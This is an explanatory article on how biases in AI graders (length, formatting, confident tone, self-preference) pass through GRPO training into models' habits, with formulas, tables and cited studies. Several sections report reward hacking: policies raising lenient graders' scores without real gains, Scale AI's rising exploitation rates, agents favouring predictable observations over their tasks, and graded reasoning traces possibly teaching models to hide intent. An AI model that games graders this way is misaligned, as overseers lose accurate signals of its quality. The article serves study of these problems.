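# How the Biases of AI Graders Change the Reasoning Style of the Models They Train

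## AI graders and the reasoning they reward

An AI grader is a language model that scores the quality of a text. Research papers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge or, when it checks mathematics, a verifier. Developers use AI graders to compare finished models and, increasingly, to train new ones. In training, the grader's score serves as a reward, so the model learns to produce text that scores higher. Some graders give higher scores to text that is long, confident or familiar-looking, whatever the quality of the reasoning, and a model trained on those scores may pick up the same style.

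### Training by reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and picks each token by probability. For any given prompt, this gives a probability distribution over all the texts the model might write, which researchers call the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by sampling responses, called rollouts, giving each a reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward responses more likely.

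The simplest rewards come from an answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with rules that no grader had to interpret. A program compared the number in the model's answer box with the known result, or ran the model's code against test cases. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers kept learned reward models out of these reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model being trained finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better.

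Answer keys have limits, though. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that a proof often has no final number to check. Models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. The team therefore trained a verifier to read whole proofs and used its score as the reward: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. In medicine, a good answer to a clinical question has to meet several requirements at once, and string comparison can't check them all.

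### Forms of grading

A clinical question from the training data of *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate the main forms. A 65 kg man has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic), with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction is risky. Suppose a policy applies the formula correctly and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning.

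A grader that gives a single score reads the question and the response, then writes a number from 1 to 10. It might give a 6 to a response with correct arithmetic and a poor recommendation, but the number doesn't show which part of the response earned it. A reward model does a similar job, but it is trained to output one number for the quality of a response without writing any text.

In a comparison, the grader sees the 780 mEq response next to one that recommends 150 mEq and picks the better one. The developers of *DeepSeek-R1* trained their reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 such comparisons. To counter known grader biases, they queried the grader four times per pair, randomizing the order of the responses each time, and kept the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset comparable in length. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses comparisons directly in training, with rewards that depend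 on how rollouts for the same prompt compare with each other. It argues that relative judgments are steadier than isolated scores.

**A rubric.** A rubric is a weighted list of criteria that the grader checks one by one. Here, in shortened form, is the rubric that Gunjal and colleagues publish for the bicarbonate question, with the verdicts a careful grader might give:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the 780 mEq response meet it? |
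|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes |
| Reads the base deficit as a reason for caution | 2 | no |
| Pitfall: gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | yes |

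*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the program adds the weights of the criteria that apply and divides by the sum of the positive weights. If the criteria that apply have weights of 5, 3 and −1, and the positive weights sum to 22, the response earns (5 + 3 − 1) / 22, or about 0.32. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also gives the grader the source passage behind each question, while the policy has to answer without it.

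Gunjal and colleagues obtained their best results from a hybrid, in which the grader reads the rubric but gives a single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the hybrid beat plain single-score training by up to 31% in relative terms. GPT-4o mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the results, so part of the gain may be a better fit to that particular grader. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, at 7%, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so its results depend much less on the grader.

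In **step-by-step grading**, the grader, or a process reward model built for the purpose, marks each step of a solution separately. In the bicarbonate case, the formula and the multiplication would pass, and the step "so give 780 mEq now" would fail. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the motive for step-by-step grading to spurious reasoning, in which a faulty argument reaches a correct answer.

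A grader can also give the right score for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could earn full reward by predicting the correct score for a flawed proof while inventing faults, so they added a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real.

### How GRPO uses the scores

All the training experiments described so far that name their algorithm use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The method samples a group of responses to the same prompt, typically eight or sixteen, and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

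Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group of eight rewards: six of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The average is 0.675, so the six responses with 0.8 are about half a standard deviation above it, and the update reinforces them equally. The response with 0.6 is slightly below the average, so the update makes it less likely, although 0.6 might have been the best reward in a weaker group.

Since only differences within the group count, a grader that adds the same bonus to every response has no effect. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a grader's score multiplies the chance that a solution succeeds, a score that is constant across the group does not change the ranking. By the same logic, a preference for long answers matters only when the answers in a group differ in length. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences when the group is otherwise nearly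 tied.

Ties waste training signal, and finer scores reduce them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced yes/no verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10, the share of tied pairs fell in all eight settings. Policies trained on the ratings scored higher on average in ten of sixteen comparisons, as judged by a larger model that had no part in their training. This is weak evidence on its own, and several of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but with the more capable of the two training graders, the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings themselves were not consistently more accurate than the yes/no verdicts.

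### Which text the grader reads

A model that reasons before it answers can produce up to three kinds of text. The reasoning trace is what it writes while working towards an answer, including false starts, and the user may or may not see it. The written-out solution is the derivation or proof it presents as its argument. The final response is everything it addresses to the user, which may contain the whole solution or only a conclusion with a few lines of explanation. For the bicarbonate question, the model might try three doses in the trace and doubt two of them. The solution would be the formula and its arithmetic, and the response would be the recommendation to the doctor.

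Developers choose whether to grade the reasoning trace, the final output, or both. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward model for helpfulness read only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the one for harmlessness also read the trace. Safety is another reason to leave traces ungraded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a trace may contain information, such as an intent to misbehave, that training discourages a model from showing in its output. A grader that rewards good-looking traces could teach the model to omit this information. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a period in the training of recent OpenAI models when graders accidentally scored the chain of thought (CoT), another name for the trace.

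Many experiments with AI graders, including Gunjal's and Zhang's, score only the response, so applying their results to private traces requires an inference. The inference is reasonable because GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the entire rollout, including the trace, whichever part the grader read. But the effect on the trace is indirect, and only measuring the traces can show its size or even its direction. For example, longer reasoning after training does not by itself show that the grader was biased, because responses also grew steadily longer in the first stage of the *DeepSeek-R1* project, which used rule-based rewards and no AI grader.

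### What counts as a bias

A grader "prefers" a text when it gives that text a higher score, and this preference can be sound. To find unsound preferences, researchers use a paired test. They copy a response, change only a surface feature such as length or confident wording while keeping the reasoning the same, and have the same grader score both versions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines bias formally. If a transformation T preserves the facts and logical structure of an answer x, an unbiased grader's expected score s satisfies E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], and a significant deviation is bias.

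A test for grader bias is cleanest when the cue is outside the answer. For example, adding a note that 92% of reviewers found a response helpful leaves the response itself unchanged. Length and tone are harder to test because a person or model has to rewrite the text, which could also change its quality. Xu and colleagues had people confirm that their rewrites of this kind kept the same rated quality.

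In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) test graders that compare two responses by adding a cue, such as a citation, to one response and checking whether the verdict flips. They try the cue on both the better and the worse response, because a bias toward citations causes errors only when the worse response has the citation, and a bias against citations causes errors only in the opposite case. Counting flips misses smaller effects, such as a cue that shifts a grader's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the winner. Such a shift still affects training that uses the probability as a reward.

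Random error can look like bias, because a grader may change its verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, repeated only 91% of its verdicts on a set of open-ended questions. They therefore subtract the changes caused by repeating the prompt from the changes seen with the cue. If a cue changes 12 verdicts in 100 and a repetition changes 9, the cue accounts for 3. They count this difference as bias only when the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 5 in 100. In training, random errors slow learning but largely cancel out over many rollouts, because they favour a long response one time and a short one the next, whereas a bias pushes the same way every time. A consistent grader can still be biased. The study also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Six of them repeated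 more than 99.7% of their verdicts on those questions, but all eight showed bias in at least three of twelve tests.

A bias can be hard to distinguish from a justified preference. If one version of the bicarbonate response gains two sentences on why the first dose should be small, it deserves a higher score because the doctor needs that information. A higher score for two added sentences that restate the question would reflect length alone. A raw correlation between length and score mixes these cases, so the paired test holds content fixed. But the rewriting can still introduce other flaws. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, and that some of the citations they used were implausible inventions, so a grader may have been right to mark those responses down.

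Researchers have looked for these biases in particular:

- Graders may give more credit to longer responses, or to responses that touch on more points, when the extra text adds nothing of value.
- Step-by-step graders may favour solutions that contain many small, safe steps.
- Confident phrasing, an expert tone or a citation may raise a score without any change in the argument.
- A familiar textbook derivation may score above an unusual one that is equally valid.
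- A grader may score text from its own model, or from a close relative, above comparable text from elsewhere.
- In a comparison, the verdict may depend on which response comes first.

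## How a grader's bias becomes a policy's habit

A biased score affects the policy only through training, which turns differences in score into differences in probability. In idealized training, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Real training departs from that formula in several ways, most importantly through GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. This division can make a tiny bias affect the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

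### The reweighting formula

A common training objective rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for moving away from the model it started as. For a prompt x, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use an objective of this kind, which training tries to make as large as possible:

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, y is a response, R(x, y) is its reward, and E is the average over the responses that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which is zero when the two models are identical. The number β is the price of each unit of movement. This problem has an exact solution:

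π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, and the grader gives one a reward of 0.70 and the other 0.72. If β is 0.02, the 0.02 gap makes the second response e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely as the first, so a 50:50 split becomes 27:73. If β is 0.2, the split becomes only about 48:52. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so how much a grader's bias changes the policy depends on the size of the bias relative to β.

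As in GRPO, adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies each product and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. A grader can therefore be lenient with law questions and harsh with mathematics without changing the policy on either.

A policy responds only to how the grader's scores vary among answers to the same prompt, and the pattern across a whole dataset can be different. If hard prompts drew long answers and low scores, for example, longer answers would tend to score lower across the dataset, even if the grader added points for length within every prompt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define a version of their bias measure that first subtracts each prompt's average score and average feature value.

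### From a bias to a longer answer

To see what a bias does, split the reward into two parts:

R = q + b · f

The first part, q, is whatever the grader awards for quality. The second is the bias: f is a surface feature such as length, and b is the number of points the grader adds per unit of it. Assume that in the starting model's answers f follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and that it is independent of q. Independence lets the quality part drop out of the calculation for f, so the new distribution of f is proportional to

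exp(−(f − m)² / 2s²) · exp(b · f / β)

Completing the square in the exponent gives −(f − m − b·s²/β)² / 2s², plus terms that do not contain f. The new distribution is therefore also normal, with the same variance, but its mean shifts from m to m + b·s²/β.

For example, suppose answers have a mean length of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the grader adds 0.02 points per 100 tokens, and β is 0.02. In units of 100 tokens, s² is 1, so the shift is 0.02 × 1 / 0.02 = 1 unit, and the mean length rises to 500 tokens. An answer of 600 tokens used to be longer than about 98% of answers and is now longer than only 84%. The average answer gains 0.02 points from the bonus and loses 0.01 to the penalty for the shift, a net gain of 0.01 even though the extra length adds no quality.

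Doubling the bias doubles the shift, but doubling the standard deviation quadruples it, because the formula uses the variance. The same grader would push the mean to 800 tokens if the standard deviation were 200, but only to 425 if it were 50. How much the starting model's answers vary in length can therefore matter more than how biased the grader is.

Lamparth and colleagues construct test cases with a version of this formula that covers several features at once. In this version, a feature that earns no points from the grader still changes if it is correlated with one that does.

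Many features are not normally distributed, and some, such as a citation, are either present or absent. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The change in any bounded feature's average equals the feature's covariance with exp(R/β) in the starting model, divided by Z. The exponential gives very high scores disproportionate weight, so a feature can spread even if the answers that have it score lower on average, provided a few of them score extremely high.

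The formula describes where training would end with a perfectly flexible model and unlimited optimization. Real runs stop earlier, and some omit the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) set β to zero because the penalty brought no improvement in its GRPO runs. With β at zero, the formula has no finite answer, since the policy would eventually put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Only the number of steps, the learning rate, the cap on each update and the maximum response length (2,048 tokens in these runs) limited how far the policy moved in that direction.

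In one study, policies were trained with small graders that gave a score without reasoning first, then evaluated with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. As training went on, the training grader's scores kept rising while the larger model's began to fall. The policies' outputs must have contained more of something that only the training grader rewarded, but the scores alone can't show whether it was length, tone or something else.

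### What GRPO's division does

A rollout's advantage is its reward after GRPO normalizes it within the group, and it sets how strongly training reinforces that rollout. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a small grader bias affects the policy much more in some groups than in others. The table shows four groups of eight rollouts in which the grader adds 0.02 for a long answer.

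| Group of eight | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong, four right, all the same length | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| Four short, four long, all equally good | 0.70 and 0.72 | 0.01 | −1 and +1 |
| Seven short, one long, all equally good | 0.70 and 0.72 | 0.0066 | −0.38 and +2.65 |
| Two each of wrong short, wrong long, right short, right long | 0, 0.02, 0.98, 1 | 0.49 | −1.02, −0.98, +0.98, +1.02 |

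In the second group, a length bonus of 0.02 produces the same advantages as the difference between failure and success does in the first. In the last group, the same bonus separates the advantages of a long answer and an equally correct short one by only 0.04, compared with 2 in the second group. A small bias therefore has the largest effect where the grader's scores show no difference in quality.

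*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general case for answers graded right or wrong. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation peaks at 0.5, when half the group's answers are right. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.5 in the first group and ±0.01 in the second, a fiftyfold difference. Trainers usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but 0.0001 would only lower the second group's advantages from 1 to 0.99.

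When the scores differ only because of length, the size of the bias cancels out. A bonus of 0.0002 would give the same advantages as one of 0.02, apart from the effect of that small constant. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in the extreme case of two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also in effect multiplies β by that standard deviation, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. They discuss normalization over a whole batch, but the algebra is the same for a group. In the second group, a β of 0.02 would act like 0.0002. If every group looked like that one, the mean-shift formula would add thousands of tokens instead of 100, far beyond any realistic length limit. The 500-token result therefore holds for undivided rewards. When rewards are divided, the penalty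 offers much less protection in nearly tied groups.

The clearest test of this mechanism is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment. An agent earned 10 points for success and a tiny extra reward for improving its prediction of what it would observe next. A program, not an AI grader, checked the predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, the extra reward made up most of the difference in reward between attempts.

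Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward. In all three cases the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no trend. They could grow that large because the trainer normalized over up to 200 individual steps at once; in a group of eight rollouts the maximum is 2.65. Success ended at 1% or less with every coefficient, and the agents had learned to make their observations predictable instead of completing tasks. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of runs without the extra reward. These results come from a single-author preprint that tested models of up to 8 billion parameters.

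Evidence from learned scores also supports this, although it concerns noise more than bias. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model and found that dropping the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%. The paper's explanation is that the division enlarges meaningless differences between close scores. GPT-4o picked the winners, so some of the gain could reflect style, but the length-corrected win rate also rose, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage".

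The amplification isn't inevitable, though. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music from Reddit threads. One version of their reward gave each title the fraction of people in the thread who had named it. They show that if only one list in a group contains a named title, a title named by one person out of 40 can earn the same advantage as a title named by all 40, but they call this a worst case, not a typical outcome. One run with this reward diverged. Another, with a control on length, trained normally, and dividing by the standard deviation improved the results.

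Their comparison also bears on how finely a grader should score. With rewards of 0 or 1 and mixed groups of eight, the standard deviation stays within a factor of about 1.5 of a constant, so dividing by it is nearly harmless. Finer ratings, like those that Zhang and colleagues tested, reduce ties, but perhaps partly because small biases break them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that when all rollouts are correct and have a reward of 1, the variance is zero and there is no useful advantage. If a grader gave the same group decimal scores and favored length, the longer rollouts would be reinforced over the shorter ones.

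Even with rewards of 0 and 1, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups the weight is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A prompt with 95% success counts about 2.3 times as much as one with 50%. When the success rate is very high or very low, rollouts rarely differ in correctness, so surface features are more likely to decide their ranking.

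GRPO can also change the length of a model's answers without any bias in the grader. In the version Liu and colleagues use, the objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 800 tokens receives half as much discouragement per token as one of 400. A comparison run with the same algorithm and a different reward can help separate this effect from a grader's bias.

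### When a bias reaches the policy

Whether a grader's bias becomes a policy's habit depends on three conditions. Rollouts for the same prompt must vary in the feature the grader favors or penalizes, the bias must point in the same direction across prompts, and there must be no stronger signal opposing it.

**Variation within a prompt.** A bias toward length can't change the answer length of a policy that always writes exactly 400 tokens, because s² in the formula is zero. For a feature that is either present or absent, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have it. With β at 0.02, a bonus of 0.02 raises a feature from 50% of answers to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%, and a feature that never occurs stays at zero.

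A grader can reinforce sycophancy only if the model is sometimes sycophantic. If a model is confident of a fact and almost never agrees with a user who gets it wrong, a grader that scores agreement higher has hardly any agreeing answers to reward.

With GRPO, a rare feature that the grader favors can still become common. A feature in 1% of answers appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, but when one answer in an otherwise tied group has it, that answer gets the maximum advantage of 2.65. The pressure toward the feature grows as more groups contain it, until about half of the answers have it. The pressure then weakens, and it disappears once every answer has the feature, because the answers no longer differ in it, even though the grader is as biased as before.

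The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so the effects of a grader's bias on different prompts add up or cancel. Suppose a grader adds 0.02 to the score per 100 tokens on half of the prompts and subtracts 0.02 per 100 tokens on the other half. A policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart would move to 500 tokens on the first and 300 on the second, with its average still at 400. It would learn a habit tied to the type of prompt rather than a general tendency toward length. If the policy can't tell them apart, the effects would cancel. A preference for whichever response comes first in a comparison also cancels if the developer shuffles the order.

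A grader's bias can shift the policy even if its direction varies across prompts. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimization, a feature increases if its covariance with the reward is positive on average across prompts. If the grader favoured length on 70% of prompts and penalized it equally strongly on the other 30%, the mean length in the example would rise by 40 tokens.

GRPO's division gives nearly tied groups more weight in this average. In the table, length produces a gap of 2 in the tied group and 0.04 in the mixed group. A grader could favour short answers on dozens of prompts where the rollouts differ in correctness, and a single tied prompt where it favours long ones could push the policy about as hard the other way. An audit that weights every prompt equally could therefore be wrong about whether training will make answers longer or shorter.

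A grader's bias becomes a policy's habit only if no stronger signal opposes it. Effects on the same feature add up in the formula. If the bias adds 0.02 points per 100 tokens and the developer subtracts 0.03, the net effect is −0.01, and the mean length falls from 400 to 350 tokens instead of rising to 500.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward model and a β of 0.02. They compared no length penalty with two strengths of penalty, running four random seeds for each setting. Mean length was 204 tokens without a penalty and 170 with the strongest one, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84. A strong enough penalty can clearly reverse the trend in length, but this doesn't show that it removes the pressure to exploit the grader in other ways.

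If longer answers contain more mistakes, the points they lose may also outweigh the bonus they get for length, but only if the grader detects the mistakes. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an answer's advantage within its group always rises with the single score the grader gives it, regardless of any qualities that score misses. A long answer with an undetected error therefore gets a larger advantage than a shorter correct one if its score is higher.

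A strong quality signal unrelated to length dilutes the bias rather than opposing it, as in the last row of the table, and only while correctness varies within the group. Once the policy solves a prompt every time, the second row applies instead, and the bias on that prompt returns to full strength. The same happens early in training on prompts where every rollout fails. For AI graders this is an inference from the algebra, but Wang's experiments contain both situations. On ALFWorld, the damage began in groups where every attempt failed. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with partial scores, it began at the first step on easy tasks, where differences in the extra reward already outweighed differences in the task score.

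## Preference for length and coverage

Verbosity bias is a grader's preference for longer responses even when the extra words add nothing. It is closely related to a preference for coverage, because a response that meets more of a rubric's criteria is usually longer.

### Findings from 2023

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers, twice per pair with the order swapped. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always picked the longer one. Because the longer answers could have been better, the team also compared GPT-4's choices with those in a dataset where people had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when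 they had chosen the longer reply and often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. A measure based on this gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5, where zero means that agreement with people does not depend on length. Both AI graders preferred longer replies more strongly than people did, though people preferred them too.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how training changed the length of models' answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, using rewards from reward models rather than prompted AI graders. The preference data behind those reward models included human labels, upvotes on a technical forum and synthetic comparisons. Mean answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on web questions, from 59 to 94 in dialogue and from 203 to 257 on technical questions.

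To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, one study sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvement within bins made up 2% of the gain on web questions, 27% in dialogue and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from answers getting longer. The share was probably highest on technical questions because those answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

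Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. On web questions, the policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. In dialogue they won 64%, against 63% for ordinary training. AI annotators picked the winners, and they may favour length themselves. But that can't fully explain the result, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of comparisons on web questions and 52% in dialogue. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to become longer.

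A grader can also favor length over correctness. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Chiang and Lee had GPT-4 grade answers to arithmetic-style questions that needed no calculation because the prompt already contained the answer. GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers, even when the long one was wrong and the short one right. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 assistants on 304 prompts that needed only a few words or one line of code, such as naming a capital city. They counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer, and the median excess differed between assistants by an order of magnitude. Because the benchmark measures finished products, it can't separate the effect of graders from that of human preferences or a developer's choices.

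### Padded and truncated answers

More recent measurements show that the bias depends on the grader. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used two kinds of answer pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a justified preference for completeness. In 50 padded pairs, a model expanded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts, typically from about 64 words to 178, so a fair grader should call a tie. In 25 truncated pairs, a program cut a thorough answer to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

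The padded pairs test for length bias. A grader that rewards length picks the padded answer, while one that rewards content calls a tie or marks the padded answer down. The truncated pairs can't reveal this bias, because both kinds of grader pick the longer answer. They rule out a grader that responds to neither length nor content, which would pick the complete answer only about half the time.

Soumik's bias score is the share of padded pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1. The table below shows the scores for five graders that Soumik tested between April and June 2025. The last column shows the correlation between the difference in length and the grader's verdict, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed in *Reliability without Validity* from 2,391 pairs of answers in MT-Bench, a benchmark with human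 verdicts. Their 21 graders included the same five models.

| Grader | Bias on padded pairs, plain prompt | Bias on padded pairs, step-by-step prompt with rubric | Picks complete over truncated answer, plain prompt | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | 0.001 |
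| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | 0.004 |

With a plain prompt, the Llama and Gemini graders favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. But with only fifty pairs, chance alone could move the score of a grader that never called a tie by about 0.27 in either direction. Claude's −0.12 is therefore compatible with no bias, and Flash's +0.24 is borderline. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large enough to trust.

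The third column matters more for training because training setups often use rubrics or ask the grader to reason. A grader that is neutral under a plain prompt may not be neutral in those setups. When Soumik asked the graders to reason step by step and score five criteria before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's score moved from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. Two of the five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, which might explain the change, but step-by-step reasoning without the rubric also moved GPT-4o to +0.26. The same elaborate prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, so a developer who chooses a prompt for its agreement with people could also introduce a length bias.

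The same graders show a strong length bias on padded pairs and almost none on MT-Bench pairs. All 21 correlations that Norman and colleagues report are below 0.011. With about 2,400 pairs, chance would usually produce correlations of around 0.02, so these are effectively zero. But MT-Bench pairs differ in quality as well as length, and quality decides most ordinary comparisons. The padded pairs are probably closer to the nearly tied groups in which GRPO enlarges a bias.

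Norman and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that verbosity bias is gone. They used a single comparison template and switched off built-in reasoning in seven of the models.

Graders also favour formatting, which often accompanies length. Soumik gave the same five graders identical content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four favoured markdown, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. In a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while those four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

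### Scale AI's rubric-training study

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, provides the most detailed evidence of how such preferences affect a trained model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended questions in medicine (12,519 prompts) and science (19,806 prompts). Language models wrote a separate rubric for each question. The training grader marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. GRPO, the training algorithm, compared 16 responses to each prompt.

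The four main runs paired each subject, medicine and science, with each training grader, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the strong GPT-OSS-120B. Three graders from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that never supplied a reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both. The weak grader erred mostly by giving too much credit. In science, about 20% of its verdicts gave credit that the panel refused.

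To follow these mistakes through training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the training grader had just begun to credit, meaning those it marked as met now but not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

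Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the newly credited criteria weigh 100 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%. The rate is a cautious estimate because a credit doesn't count as rejected if even one panel member accepts it.

During training under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak grader's ordinary errors would produce roughly the starting level seen in medicine. By the panel's count, the untrained model met only about a quarter of the rubric weight, so 10 false credits in every 100 verdicts would make up around a third of all the credit given.

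The exploitation rate could also rise because real gains were running out, which would leave a larger share of errors among the new credits. Other measurements suggest that this was part of the cause. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training grader's score kept rising. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate rose by the same amount, about 25 points, when models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on medicine with the weak grader, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

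The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the grader gave full credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some. In 35% it credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. These errors probably favour long answers, because a response that mentions more topics gives a lenient grader more chances to find a match, although the study did not test this directly.

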